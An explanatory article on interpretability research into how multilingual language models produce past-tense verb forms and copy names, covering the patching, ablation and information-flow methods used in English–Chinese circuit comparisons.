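# How multilingual language models inflect verbs: circuits for the past tense and related forms

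## What inflection requires of a language model

Inflection is a change in a word's form that marks a grammatical property such as tense, person or number. Most English verbs mark the past by adding "-ed" to the stem, the form without an ending, so "visit" becomes "visited". Some verbs are irregular, such as "go", which becomes "went". A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict text, learns to make such changes without anyone writing grammatical rules into it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside these models, want to know which internal parts produce these forms. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied this question in multilingual models by comparing English, which marks the past on the verb, with Chinese, which does not.

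### Verb endings in English, Spanish and Chinese

Languages differ in what a verb's form shows. In Spanish the ending changes with the subject, so "hablo" means "I speak", "hablas" means "you speak" and "habla" means "he or she speaks". In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) use "conjugation" to mean changes like these, which depend on the subject's person and number. English has only a remnant of conjugation in the present tense, the "-s" of "she speaks", and Chinese has none.

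Tense varies in the same way. The linguists Dahl and Velupillai, who mapped past tenses for the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, point out that "yesterday" rules out the present form in English, even though the word already gives the time. Grammar does not need this redundancy, though it looks necessary to speakers of European languages. Of the 222 languages in their sample, 88 have no grammatical marking of the past. At the other extreme, Yagua has five past suffixes, which separate this morning from yesterday and yesterday from the distant past.

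Chinese verbs carry no tense ending. Mandarin readers infer that an event is in the past largely from time expressions such as 昨天 ("yesterday"), as Wang notes in a doctoral thesis. Mandarin does mark aspect, which concerns how an event unfolds (for instance, whether it is complete or still going on) rather than when it happens. The particle 了 (*le*) after a verb marks completion, even when the event is in the future. In 明天我吃了饭就走 ("tomorrow I will leave once I have eaten"), 了 follows the verb for eating, and the meal is still to come. English speakers often mistake 了 for a past tense because completed events are usually in the past. At the end of a sentence, 了 signals a change of situation and can also be used when talking about the future, as in the University of Colorado Boulder's (2024) example 我明天会去旅行了 ("I will go on a trip tomorrow").

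Peyraube (2024), in *New Perspectives on Tense and Aspect in Chinese*, describes the view that Chinese has no tense category as generally accepted, but also names scholars who disagree. The dispute matters little for a model that predicts written text, because the verb is written the same way whichever side is right.

### How a transformer predicts a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a whole word or a piece of one, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. It assigns every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next.

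If "visited" is a single token, the model selects it from the vocabulary as a whole instead of writing "visit" and then attaching "-ed". "Visit" and "visited" are separate entries, and nothing in them records that they share five letters, so the model has to learn any relation between them from text.

Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at a given position is always the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Later layers can use whatever earlier ones added, unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

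Each layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP or FFN). An attention head moves information between positions. For the current position *i* it computes a set of weights *A*, one for each position *j* up to and including the current one, and uses them to mix what it reads there:

output at *i* = *W*ₒ · Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ · *W*ᵥ · *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*. The matrix *W*ᵥ determines what the head reads from it, and *W*ₒ determines how the head writes the result into the stream at position *i*. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the positions a head attends to are therefore determined separately from the information it takes from them. Several heads run in parallel in a layer, and their outputs add together.

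Unlike an attention head, a feed-forward layer takes the vector at one position, transforms it and adds the result back at the same position. It therefore processes just one token at a time (Rose-Hulman course slides, 2025). If an earlier word matters for the next prediction, an attention head has to bring the information over before a feed-forward layer can use it. The feed-forward layer's use of that information is less constrained and less well understood. Elhage and colleagues left these layers out of most of their analysis and reported much less success in understanding them.

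After the last layer the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each vocabulary entry. The result is one score per token, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *t* = exp(logit of *t*) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The final vector is the sum of what each component wrote to the stream, so the logit of "visited" is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step, with one term per component. The term for an attention head measures how much that head directly raised or lowered the logit. But a head may matter mainly because later components use its output. To detect this indirect effect, researchers have to intervene by replacing a component's output with another (patching) or removing it (ablation).

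Researchers refer to heads by layer and number. Head 19.4 is head 4 in layer 19, and both counts start from zero.

A circuit is a set of such components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, describes it more loosely as the part of a model "that does some understandable computation". One of the well-understood examples in that glossary is the induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before. The later head uses this information to find a previous occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it, so that the model can continue a repeated phrase. Neither head could do this alone, so the definition of a circuit includes the connections. A circuit is a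 hypothesis about the model, and it can be incomplete or wrong.

### A prompt with three subtasks

Zhang and colleagues built their study of tense on a very short text. With the verb "visit" it reads:

"Now I visit. Yesterday I also ___"

The expected next token is "visited". If each word and the full stop count as one token, the prompt has seven tokens, and the model must predict the next one from the vector at "also". The verb is four positions before "also", and "Yesterday" is two positions before it.

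To get from there to "visited", the model has to identify the verb from earlier text, because nothing in "Yesterday I also" points to visiting. A model that used only those words might well continue with "went" or "had". The model also has to infer the past tense, which it can do from "Yesterday", and produce the one vocabulary entry that is both a form of "visit" and a past tense. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. A model might produce "walked", which has the right tense but the wrong verb, or leave "visit" uninflected. It could even have both the verb and the tense in its final vector and still assign a higher probability to "visiting" than to "visited".

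Finding the verb and registering the past both depend on words at other positions, so attention heads must take part in them. Producing the form is different. Once the identity of the verb and the need for a past tense are both present at "also", a feed-forward layer could combine them on the spot. It is also possible that no component combines them at all. Suppose that one head raises the scores of all forms of "visit" by 3 and another raises the scores of all past-tense verbs by 2. The numbers are invented, and the probabilities assume that only these four candidates exist:

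| Candidate | From the verb | From the past | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visited | 3 | 2 | 5 | 84% |
| visit | 3 | 0 | 3 | 11% |
| walked | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4% |
| walk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

This simple model picks "visited" because it is the only candidate that receives both contributions, although no part of the model applies a rule for forming the past. The three subtasks therefore describe what the prompt requires. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a real model has a separate part for each.

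Zhang and colleagues also reversed the prompt to "Yesterday I visited. Now I also ___", where the answer is "visit". The two versions form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in what changes the correct answer. The researchers took the verbs from an existing collection of English verb tenses and kept only the 62 regular verbs that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary in both English and Chinese. They excluded irregular verbs because these pose problems of their own.

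The Chinese version translates the English word for word. With 参观, one of the Chinese verbs for "visit", it reads:

"现在我参观。昨天我也___"

现在 is "now", 我 is "I", 昨天 is "yesterday" and 也 is "also". The expected answer is 参观, the same word that appeared in the first sentence. The model still has to find which verb is meant, but it no longer has to produce a new form, because the verb has only one. The word 昨天 doesn't affect the form of the answer either. It may affect what comes next, since a Chinese writer might add 了 after the verb, but 了 leaves the verb unchanged. The answer is still 参观 when the prompt is reversed. Chinese therefore has no minimal pair for tense, which limits the experiments researchers can run and how they can score the model.

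### Why the models are small

To trace a prediction to single heads, researchers must be able to read and alter every intermediate vector, which in practice requires a model with published weights. Zhang and colleagues note that the field's methods also rely heavily on manual inspection and so scale badly to larger models. Elhage and colleagues had earlier proposed starting with the simplest models and working up, in the hope that patterns found there would recur in larger ones. Their models had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3.

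The models in the English–Chinese study lie between these extremes. BLOOM-560M has about 560 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and Qwen2-0.5B has about half a billion. Zhang and colleagues used BLOOM for another task in the same study but switched to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-0.5B for tense, because BLOOM did badly at it in Chinese. They measured this with the zero-rank rate, the share of prompts on which the correct token is the model's most likely prediction. On the Chinese prompts about yesterday, BLOOM reached 12.9% and Qwen about 26%. On the reversed prompts, BLOOM reached 1.6% and Qwen 21%. Qwen did worse than BLOOM in English, with a rate of 58.1% on the "yesterday" prompts compared with BLOOM's 80.7%.

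Even Qwen ranks the expected Chinese verb first on only about one prompt in four. This may be partly because "yesterday I also" has many sensible continuations in either language. Still, the Chinese side of the comparison relies on a behaviour the model shows only weakly.

### One set of components or several

The two versions of the prompt have nearly the same meaning and word order, and both require the model to find the verb, but only the English version requires it to change the verb's form. A multilingual model could handle this in several ways. It might use the same components for both languages, so that removing an important head would harm its predictions of both "visited" and 参观. It might use a separate set for each language, so that damaging one set would leave the other intact. Or it might find the verb with the same heads in both languages and use additional components when an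 English verb needs a past form.

Zhang and colleagues explain why the answer is hard to predict. Models often reuse the same components for tasks that people would regard as different, which makes sharing more likely. But neural networks also tend to separate things that people regard as the same when their surface forms differ, and English and Chinese share almost no surface forms. Some earlier studies of multilingual models reported language-specific representations, while others found that what a model learned in one language carried over to languages that bore it little visible resemblance.

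Whether two languages use the same components also matters in practice. If they do, an explanation or correction developed in English may also work in the other language. Gidi and colleagues make this point about alignment methods, which developers use to make a model behave as they intend, and warn that these methods may not transfer where the components differ.

English and Chinese differ in script and vocabulary as well as in tense marking, so comparing the two may not show whether a component active only in English serves the past tense or English in general. Gidi and colleagues therefore turned to subject-verb agreement and compared 29 languages. In 24 of them the verb changes with its subject, in four it does not change in the forms tested, and in English it changes only in the third person singular.

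## Finding the responsible components: patching, ablation and information flow

A small language model has hundreds of attention heads, and all of them run on every prompt, so researchers need a way to tell which ones help produce "visited". They can swap or remove a component's output and measure how the prediction changes. They can also calculate how much each component contributed without intervening. Zhang and colleagues did both, partly because the most precise interventions require a pair of contrasting prompts, and Chinese has no such pairs for tense.

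### Swapping one head's output between two prompts

Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run of the model with its output from another run. For tense, the two runs use the English minimal pair. The clean prompt ends in "Yesterday I also ___", with the answer "visited", and the corrupted prompt is the reversed version, with the answer "visit". "Corrupted" here means only that the prompt calls for the other answer. The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

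Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with the stored one. Let the later layers compute as usual and record the logits.

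Researchers then repeat the third run for every other head. The second and third runs differ only in the replaced head's output, so any change in the logits is an effect of that head.

The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit of "visited" minus the logit of "visit". To make heads and prompts comparable, researchers express the change as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

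recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The logits below are invented.

| Run | "visited" | "visit" | Difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 14 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, one head's output from the clean run | 11 | 11.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
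| Clean prompt, the same head's output from the corrupted run | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.6 |

In the third row, the patch raises the difference from −2 to −0.5. That is 1.5 of a possible 5, so the recovery is 0.3. A head that works against the correct answer can have a negative recovery.

A head that raises the logits of "visited" and "visit" equally leaves the logit difference unchanged. Zhang and Nanda count this as an advantage, because it keeps general-purpose heads out of the results. For verbs it is also a drawback, because a head that finds the verb in the earlier sentence and raises the logits of all its forms helps produce the answer but has little or no effect on the logit difference.

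### Whether the model needs a head or the head can restore the answer

The last two rows of the table describe the same head, patched in opposite directions. In their study of verb agreement, Gidi and colleagues put clean outputs into the corrupted run, which tests whether a head can restore the right answer by itself. Zhang and colleagues put corrupted outputs into the clean run, which tests whether the model needs the head to keep the right answer. In the invented example, patching in the head's clean output restores 30% of the gap, and patching in its corrupted output removes 40% of it.

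Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the two tests can disagree completely. Suppose the model favours "visited" only if heads A and B both signal the past. Restoring just one of them in the corrupted run has no effect, because the other still signals the present, so this test misses both heads. Corrupting either head in the clean run changes the answer, so that test finds both. Now suppose a signal from either head is enough. Corrupting one head then has no effect because the other still works, so only patching clean activations into the corrupted run reveals them.

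In real models, other components can compensate when one is disabled. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ___" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Three heads do most of the copying of the name to the output, but disabling all three reduced the logit difference by only 5% because other heads compensated. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, such compensation is usually partial, so an important head tends to look less important than it is but still shows up in the results.

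A late head's clean output already reflects what the earlier layers computed on the clean prompt. Restoring that head alone can therefore recover the answer, even though the head depends on many earlier components.

Because of these differences, the English–Chinese study and the agreement study could have listed different heads even if they had examined the same model and verbs. Patching in both directions avoids having to choose one. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, comparing short Python programs whose comments and names matched the code with versions where they conflicted. They patched the residual stream at each layer and token, which locates information more coarsely than patching single heads.

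### Tracing effects back from the logits

Ordinary patching lets a change spread to every later layer. If patching a head has a large effect, the head may write to the answer itself, or it may influence another head that does. Path patching separates these cases by letting the change reach only a chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues carried it out as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
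2. Run the clean prompt again with every head fixed at its clean output, except the one under study, which gets its corrupted output. Feed-forward layers compute as usual.
3. Record what arrives at the receiver, which may be the final vector or the input to a later head.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, and measure how far the logit difference has moved.

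When the receiver is the final vector, the result is the head's direct effect on the logits, meaning the effect that does not pass through any other attention head. This includes effects that pass through feed-forward layers, because those layers recompute their outputs in step 2. A tense head that acted only through a late feed-forward layer would still count as a direct influence.

Researchers then work backward. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that acted directly on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two had been lowering the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's. The researchers next looked for earlier heads that influenced the attention of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, using the inputs that control this attention as the new receivers. Repeating such steps gave them a circuit of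 26 heads. Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to find the heads that signal the past tense in English.

### How the choice of prompts and score changes the result

Patching can detect a component only if its output differs between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda showed this on the same task in GPT-2 small. They detected at most one of the three main name-copying heads when they changed the second "John" to "Mary", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the two names at the start of the sentence.

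The two prompts in the English tense pair differ in three of their seven tokens. "Now" and "Yesterday" trade places, and the verb in the first sentence switches between "visit" and "visited". A head could therefore stand out because it responds to the time word just before the gap or to the form of the earlier verb, and this pair alone cannot distinguish the two. Both prompts use the same verb, so the pair is poorly suited to finding the heads that identify which verb is meant.

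The choice of score also affects which components patching identifies. Zhang and Nanda advise against using the probability of the correct answer, because it can miss heads that work against that answer. In one of their experiments, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompts. No patch could lower that by more than 0.03, so head 11.10 went undetected, although it showed up when they used the logit difference. Probability also distorts the size of effects. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

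The logit difference can rise because the correct answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls, so a patch that merely disrupts the model can look helpful. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

Some researchers create the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of important words, which saves them from writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words. On factual questions put to GPT-2 XL, the effect of the middle feed-forward layers peaked two to five times higher with noise than with replaced words. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training. In GPT-2 small, the name-copying heads normally gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention, but with noise they gave the two names similar shares, 0.26 and 0.21. The tense and agreement studies avoided this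 problem by using real words in both prompts. But Zhang and Nanda tested only patching from the clean run into the corrupted one, so their comparisons do not directly cover the direction used for tense.

### Reading a head's output as words

Once researchers have found a head, they want to know what it contributes. Each component contributes one term to a logit, so researchers can calculate a single head's term for any word from the vector that the model stores for that word:

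score of token *t* from head *h* = (output of *h*) · (stored vector of *t*)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Sorting the vocabulary by this score shows which words the head promotes most. The scores are only approximate shares of the logits, because the model rescales the final vector before computing them. Wang and colleagues ignored the rescaling after finding that approximating it gave similar results.

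Zhang and colleagues also added up each head's scores separately for English past forms, English present forms and Chinese verbs. This helped them find heads that patching tends to underrate. A head that promotes past and present forms alike barely changes the logit difference, but it scores highly on both groups. They call such heads copy heads.

A promoted word may still lose out, because other components can cancel what the head wrote, and the projection misses the head's indirect effects.

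### Removing a component

The three common versions of ablation differ in what takes the place of the original output.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. It needs no second prompt or other data, but zero is an arbitrary value. An attention head may add roughly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may depend on that vector. Zeroing the head's output removes this constant part along with the prompt-specific information. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.

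Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of prompts matters. Averaging a tense head over equal numbers of past and present prompts would mix its past and present signals, but averaging over past prompts alone would preserve the past signal and make the head look unimportant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because their original sentences all repeated a name, and an average over those would have preserved that clue.

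Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different prompt. If that prompt is the corrupted one, this is the same as patching corrupted outputs into the clean run. The replacement is an output the model produces on some text, so later layers are less likely to receive something unlike anything in training.

Zhang and colleagues used zero ablation throughout. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing models that score other models' answers, recommends zero ablation when no contrasting pair is available, but warns that it always puts the model in an unnatural state. That state may cause some of the drop seen after zeroing a head, so a large drop is weaker evidence than the same drop after a swap between matched prompts.

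### Information flow without a second prompt

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, calculate contributions from a single ordinary run. Because each vector in the residual stream is a running sum, they can measure how close each part of it is to the total:

proximity of part *z* to total *y* = max(‖*y*‖ − ‖*z* − *y*‖, 0)

importance of *z* = proximity of *z* / sum of the proximities of all parts

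The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In an invented example with two entries per vector, the total (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The total has length 6, and the three parts are at distances 3, 4 and 5 from it, so their proximities are 3, 2 and 1, and their importances are 50%, 33% and 17%. A part that points directly away from the total gets zero, however large it is.

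For an attention head, the parts are its separate contributions from each earlier position. The algorithm starts at the final vector and keeps only contributions whose importance exceeds a threshold. It then moves to the vectors they came from and repeats the selection until it reaches the input tokens. Zhang and colleagues followed Ferrando and Voita in setting the threshold at 0.03, or 3% of the total. A head counts as activated on a prompt if the algorithm keeps at least one of its contributions. Its activation frequency is the share of prompts on which it is activated.

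The threshold is a practical choice. Ferrando and Voita used 0.03 to compare heads in GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Llama 2, a larger model. Activation frequency does not measure how much a head contributes, since heads that contribute 4% and 40% both count as activated.

This method needs no minimal pair because it never compares two runs. It took five seconds on 50 examples of the task with names, compared with eight minutes for an automated method based on patching. Ferrando and Voita add that its results do not depend on the choice of a contrasting prompt. They examined a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17__" with a later year. When the start year in the contrasting prompt ended in "01", the same heads mattered for both prompts. When it ended in "00", the heads known for comparing numbers mattered less on the contrasting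 prompt, so these two reasonable contrasts would have given different circuits.

The absence of a contrast also explains why the method finds larger, less specific circuits. It picks up every component that contributed substantially to the prediction, including heads that do routine work on almost any text, such as passing along information about the previous token. In the task with names, Ferrando and Voita found several heads that were active on nearly every prompt but were not in Wang and colleagues' circuit. These heads dropped out when the researchers subtracted activation frequencies for a contrasting set of prompts.

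Such routine heads inflate the apparent overlap between languages. In BLOOM, Zhang and colleagues compared activation frequencies on English and Chinese versions of the task with names and found a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Activation frequencies on the English version of that task and on the English tense task also correlated, at 0.48, although the two tasks have little in common grammatically. They suggest that the heads common to both tasks may be important in general, but they did not test this.

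Importance also doesn't measure causal effect, since a head may supply a large part of a vector without affecting the choice between "visited" and "visit". The scores of heads and feed-forward layers aren't directly comparable either. The method splits attention into many small contributions but treats each feed-forward layer as one piece, so feed-forward layers generally score higher.

### Accuracy, zero-rank rate and change in rank

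After removing a component, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the model still did the task. For English they used accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model gives the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the other form. The model is correct on a "yesterday" prompt if "visited" is more probable than "visit", which means the logit difference is positive. The zero-rank rate is stricter because the correct form must be more probable than every other word in the vocabulary.

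The two measures diverge widely in Qwen's English results. On the "yesterday" prompts, its accuracy is 96.8% but its zero-rank rate is only 58.1%. It nearly always ranks the past form of the right verb above the alternative form, but on about four prompts in ten it ranks some other word above both. On the reversed prompts, accuracy falls to 69.4% and the zero-rank rate to 24.2%. So on about three reversed prompts in ten, the model ranks "visited" above "visit" where "visit" is correct, and the corrupted run does not provide the opposite answer that patching is meant to exploit. To address this, Gidi and colleagues discarded prompts on which the model failed to produce the right form.

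Both measures change only when the correct word crosses a threshold. If removing a head greatly lowers the logit of "visited" but the word still ranks first, neither measure changes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such measures suitable for confirming a finding but risky when searching for components, where small contributions matter.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the average change in rank, meaning how many places a word moves up or down the model's list of predictions after an ablation. This reveals shifts further down the list, but a word can rise simply because the words above it fell. A few prompts can also dominate the average. If a verb dropped 10 places on nine prompts and 1,910 places on a tenth, the average drop would be 200.

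### Why the Chinese prompts cannot be patched for tense

The answer is 参观 in both versions of the Chinese prompt, so the logit difference would be the logit of 参观 minus itself, which is zero in every run. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is then also zero, and the recovery formula becomes zero divided by zero. Accuracy is undefined too, because there is no second form to compare with 参观. Gidi and colleagues had the same problem in languages without agreement and instead used a score based only on the correct word's logit.

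Zhang and colleagues instead ran path patching on English only and relied on the other methods for the comparison:

| Method | Needs a minimal pair | Intervenes on the model | Used on tense prompts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching | Yes | Yes | English |
| Information flow routes | No | No | English and Chinese |
| Vocabulary projection | No | No | English and Chinese |
| Zero ablation | No | Yes | English and Chinese |

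The evidence for the two languages is therefore uneven. Zhang and colleagues could search for English tense heads by their effect on the prediction and then check what removing them did to Chinese, but they could not run the same search in Chinese. If Qwen has heads that respond to 昨天 ("yesterday"), for instance by preparing the model to produce 了 after the verb, path patching could not have found them. Information flow routes might have, but only if those heads contributed enough to pass the threshold while the model was predicting the verb. The causal evidence for Chinese comes from zero ablation, the crudest of the interventions.

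Although Chinese lacks a pair of prompts that differ in tense, two Chinese prompts can still differ in their verb, for example with 参观 in one and a different verb in the other. Patching between them would trace how the model finds the verb, and the same method would work in English. Zhang and colleagues patched only the tense contrast, so their evidence on how the model finds the verb comes mainly from projection and ablation.

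## Copying the verb: attention heads that English and Chinese share

To produce "visited" or 参观, a model has to find a verb that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers know more about how models do this with names, so Zhang and colleagues began with the indirect object task that Wang and colleagues had analysed in GPT-2 small. One of their prompts reads:

"Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to ___"

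The answer is "Mary". The task is the same in English and Chinese because neither language changes the form of a name. Each prompt also has a right and a wrong name in both languages, so researchers can use path patching in Chinese, which they could not do for tense.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

A model can solve the task by finding the name that occurs twice and predicting the other one. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found five main types of attention head that together do this:

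- **Duplicate-token heads** operate at the second "Susan". They attend to the first "Susan" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
- **Previous-token heads** operate at "and", the word after the first "Susan". They record there that the preceding token was "Susan".
- **Induction heads** operate at the second "Susan". They use the record at "and" to find the place where "Susan" occurred before, which gives the model a second signal that the name is a repeat.
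- **S-inhibition heads** (S stands for "subject") operate at the final "to". They attend to the second "Susan", bring over the signals stored there and so reduce the attention that the next group of heads pays to "Susan".
- **Name-mover heads** also operate at the final "to". They attend to the names in the text and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. With attention to "Susan" reduced, this is mostly "Mary".

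Induction heads normally raise the logit of the token that followed the current one last time, which here would be "and". In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens.

They did check that name movers copy names in general. They took the vectors of individual names from an early layer and passed them through the matrices that determine what a head writes. For each of the three main name movers, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

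The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, but position matters more. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they instead used sentences with other names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% of that size. A signal such as "the repeated name came first" does not depend on the names, which may make it easier for a model to use the same heads in another language.

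Because the circuit relies on repetition, repeating the correct name as well can cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into prompts whose answer was "Mary", GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence that repeated the subject's name did not cause this increase.

### The same circuit in BLOOM

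Zhang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates. They translated the templates and names into Chinese with ChatGPT, and native speakers checked the results. One Chinese prompt reads:

"当玛丽和约翰去商店，约翰把小吃给了___"

The Chinese prompt means "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the snack to ___". The particle 把 places the snack before the verb, so the prompt ends just before the recipient, as it does in English.

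The researchers tested BLOOM-560M in both languages, along with two separately trained models, GPT-2 small for English and CPM-distilled for Chinese. They measured accuracy by comparing the right name with the wrong one.

| Model | Language | Accuracy | Zero-rank rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | English | 100% | 96% |
| BLOOM-560M | Chinese | 95% | 93% |
| GPT-2 small | English | 99.5% | 97.5% |
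| CPM-distilled | Chinese | 84.5% | 57.5% |

BLOOM does the task well in both languages, so this comparison rests on firmer ground than the one for tense.

Zhang and colleagues ran path patching separately on BLOOM's English and Chinese prompts and found mostly the same heads at each step. To check what the heads do, they repeated Wang and colleagues' tests, such as measuring whether a suspected duplicate-token head attends to repeated tokens in random sequences. They found all the main types of head from GPT-2 small, and most heads had the same role in both languages. They do not give the overlap as a percentage.

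They also applied information flow routes to 50 examples in each language. This gave the correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.48 between the English name and tense tasks.

### What 0.72 against 0.48 shows

Heads that are active on every text can raise such a correlation on their own, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has 100 heads, each either always or never active on a given task. Twenty are active on every text, and each task uses ten more. If two tasks share none of those ten, the correlation is still 0.52. If they share five, it is 0.76, and if they share all ten, it is 1. The 0.48 in BLOOM could therefore come entirely from heads that are active on every text. The higher figure suggests that the English and Chinese name prompts share something more, but in this invented model five extra shared heads would produce a rise that large.

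Part of the difference in similarity, 0.72 against 0.48, may come from the form of the prompts rather than the steps for choosing a name. The Chinese prompts are translations of the English ones, with the names in the same order and the gap in the same place, while the tense prompts differ from the name prompts in length, layout and the kind of word they require. Comparing the name task with another English task of similar layout would have given a stricter baseline.

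The baseline of 0.48 could also be too high. Both tasks behind it are in English, so heads that are active on English text in general may have raised it. Such heads could not raise the correlation between English and Chinese. If BLOOM has many of them, the right baseline for comparing languages is below 0.48, and 0.72 is stronger evidence of shared heads than it looks. Correlating the English name task with the Chinese tense task would have tested this.

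Other models have both general-purpose heads and heads that favour some languages. In Llama 2-7B, Ferrando and Voita found that previous-token heads were among the most important heads in their layers on ordinary web text. These heads also belong to the circuit for names, so subtracting generic heads would remove part of that circuit. Ferrando and Voita also compared English sentences with Russian, Italian and Spanish ones. Some heads were important mainly for the non-English text, and the most active of these promoted tokens from several languages but not English. They found no heads specific to a single language and suggested that the training data may have contained too little text in each language.

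The path patching results are better evidence that BLOOM uses the same circuit in both languages, because they mostly exclude routine heads. Zhang and colleagues found a similar overlap when they repeated the analysis in Qwen.

### Similar circuits in separately trained models

A multilingual model might use the same heads for English and Chinese only because it learned both languages at once. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a compressed version of a Chinese model. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters but learned from different texts.

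Head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so researchers could compare GPT-2 small and CPM only by what their heads do. They found duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads in both. In CPM, two name movers (8.9 and 9.10) copy the correct name, while a third (11.7) copies both names. CPM has one S-inhibition head, 7.0, compared with four in GPT-2 small. When the researchers ablated 7.0, the name movers promoted both names instead of favouring the correct one.

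The circuits differ in the heads that lower a name's logit. GPT-2 small has two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the correct name. Zhang and colleagues found no such heads in CPM, but they did find one head, 11.2, that helps the model by lowering the logit of the repeated name. They call it a copy-suppression head and describe it as reading directly from the duplicate-token heads.

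The difference may be smaller than these labels suggest. The term "copy suppression" comes from McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), who studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, in *Copy Suppression*. The head lowers a word's score when earlier layers predict that word and it has already appeared in the text. In "All's fair in love and ___", earlier layers predict "love". Head 10.7 attends to the previous "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". When they removed everything the head does except this behaviour, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

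The same behaviour explains why 10.7 works against the right answer in the task with names. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so 10.7 lowers its logit. It is less clear whether CPM's head 11.2 works the same way. It would have to respond to names the model is about to predict, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe it as responding to names that occur twice.

The difference between the two models does not seem to come from their languages either. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) repeats the analysis of names on GPT-2 Medium, a larger model from the same family as GPT-2 small. GPT-2 Medium's negative head, 19.1, attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model just as CPM's head does. In this respect, the larger English model is closer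 to the Chinese model than to GPT-2 small.

### Three heads that promote the verb in Qwen

In Qwen, path patching on the tense task identified heads that promote past-tense forms whichever verb the prompt contains, so these heads cannot explain how the model produces "visited" rather than "walked". Zhang and colleagues point to the copy heads to explain the choice of verb. These heads score highly on both past and present forms, and the main ones are 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13.

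These heads promote the verb in the prompt and its other forms, but also synonyms, antonyms and words with similar spelling, so they copy less exactly than their name suggests. Zhang and colleagues report that on an English prompt with "visit", the heads also promote 参观 and 访问, two Chinese verbs for "visit". The heads' output therefore seems to reflect the verb's meaning as well as its spelling, and other parts of the model have to determine the language and the form.

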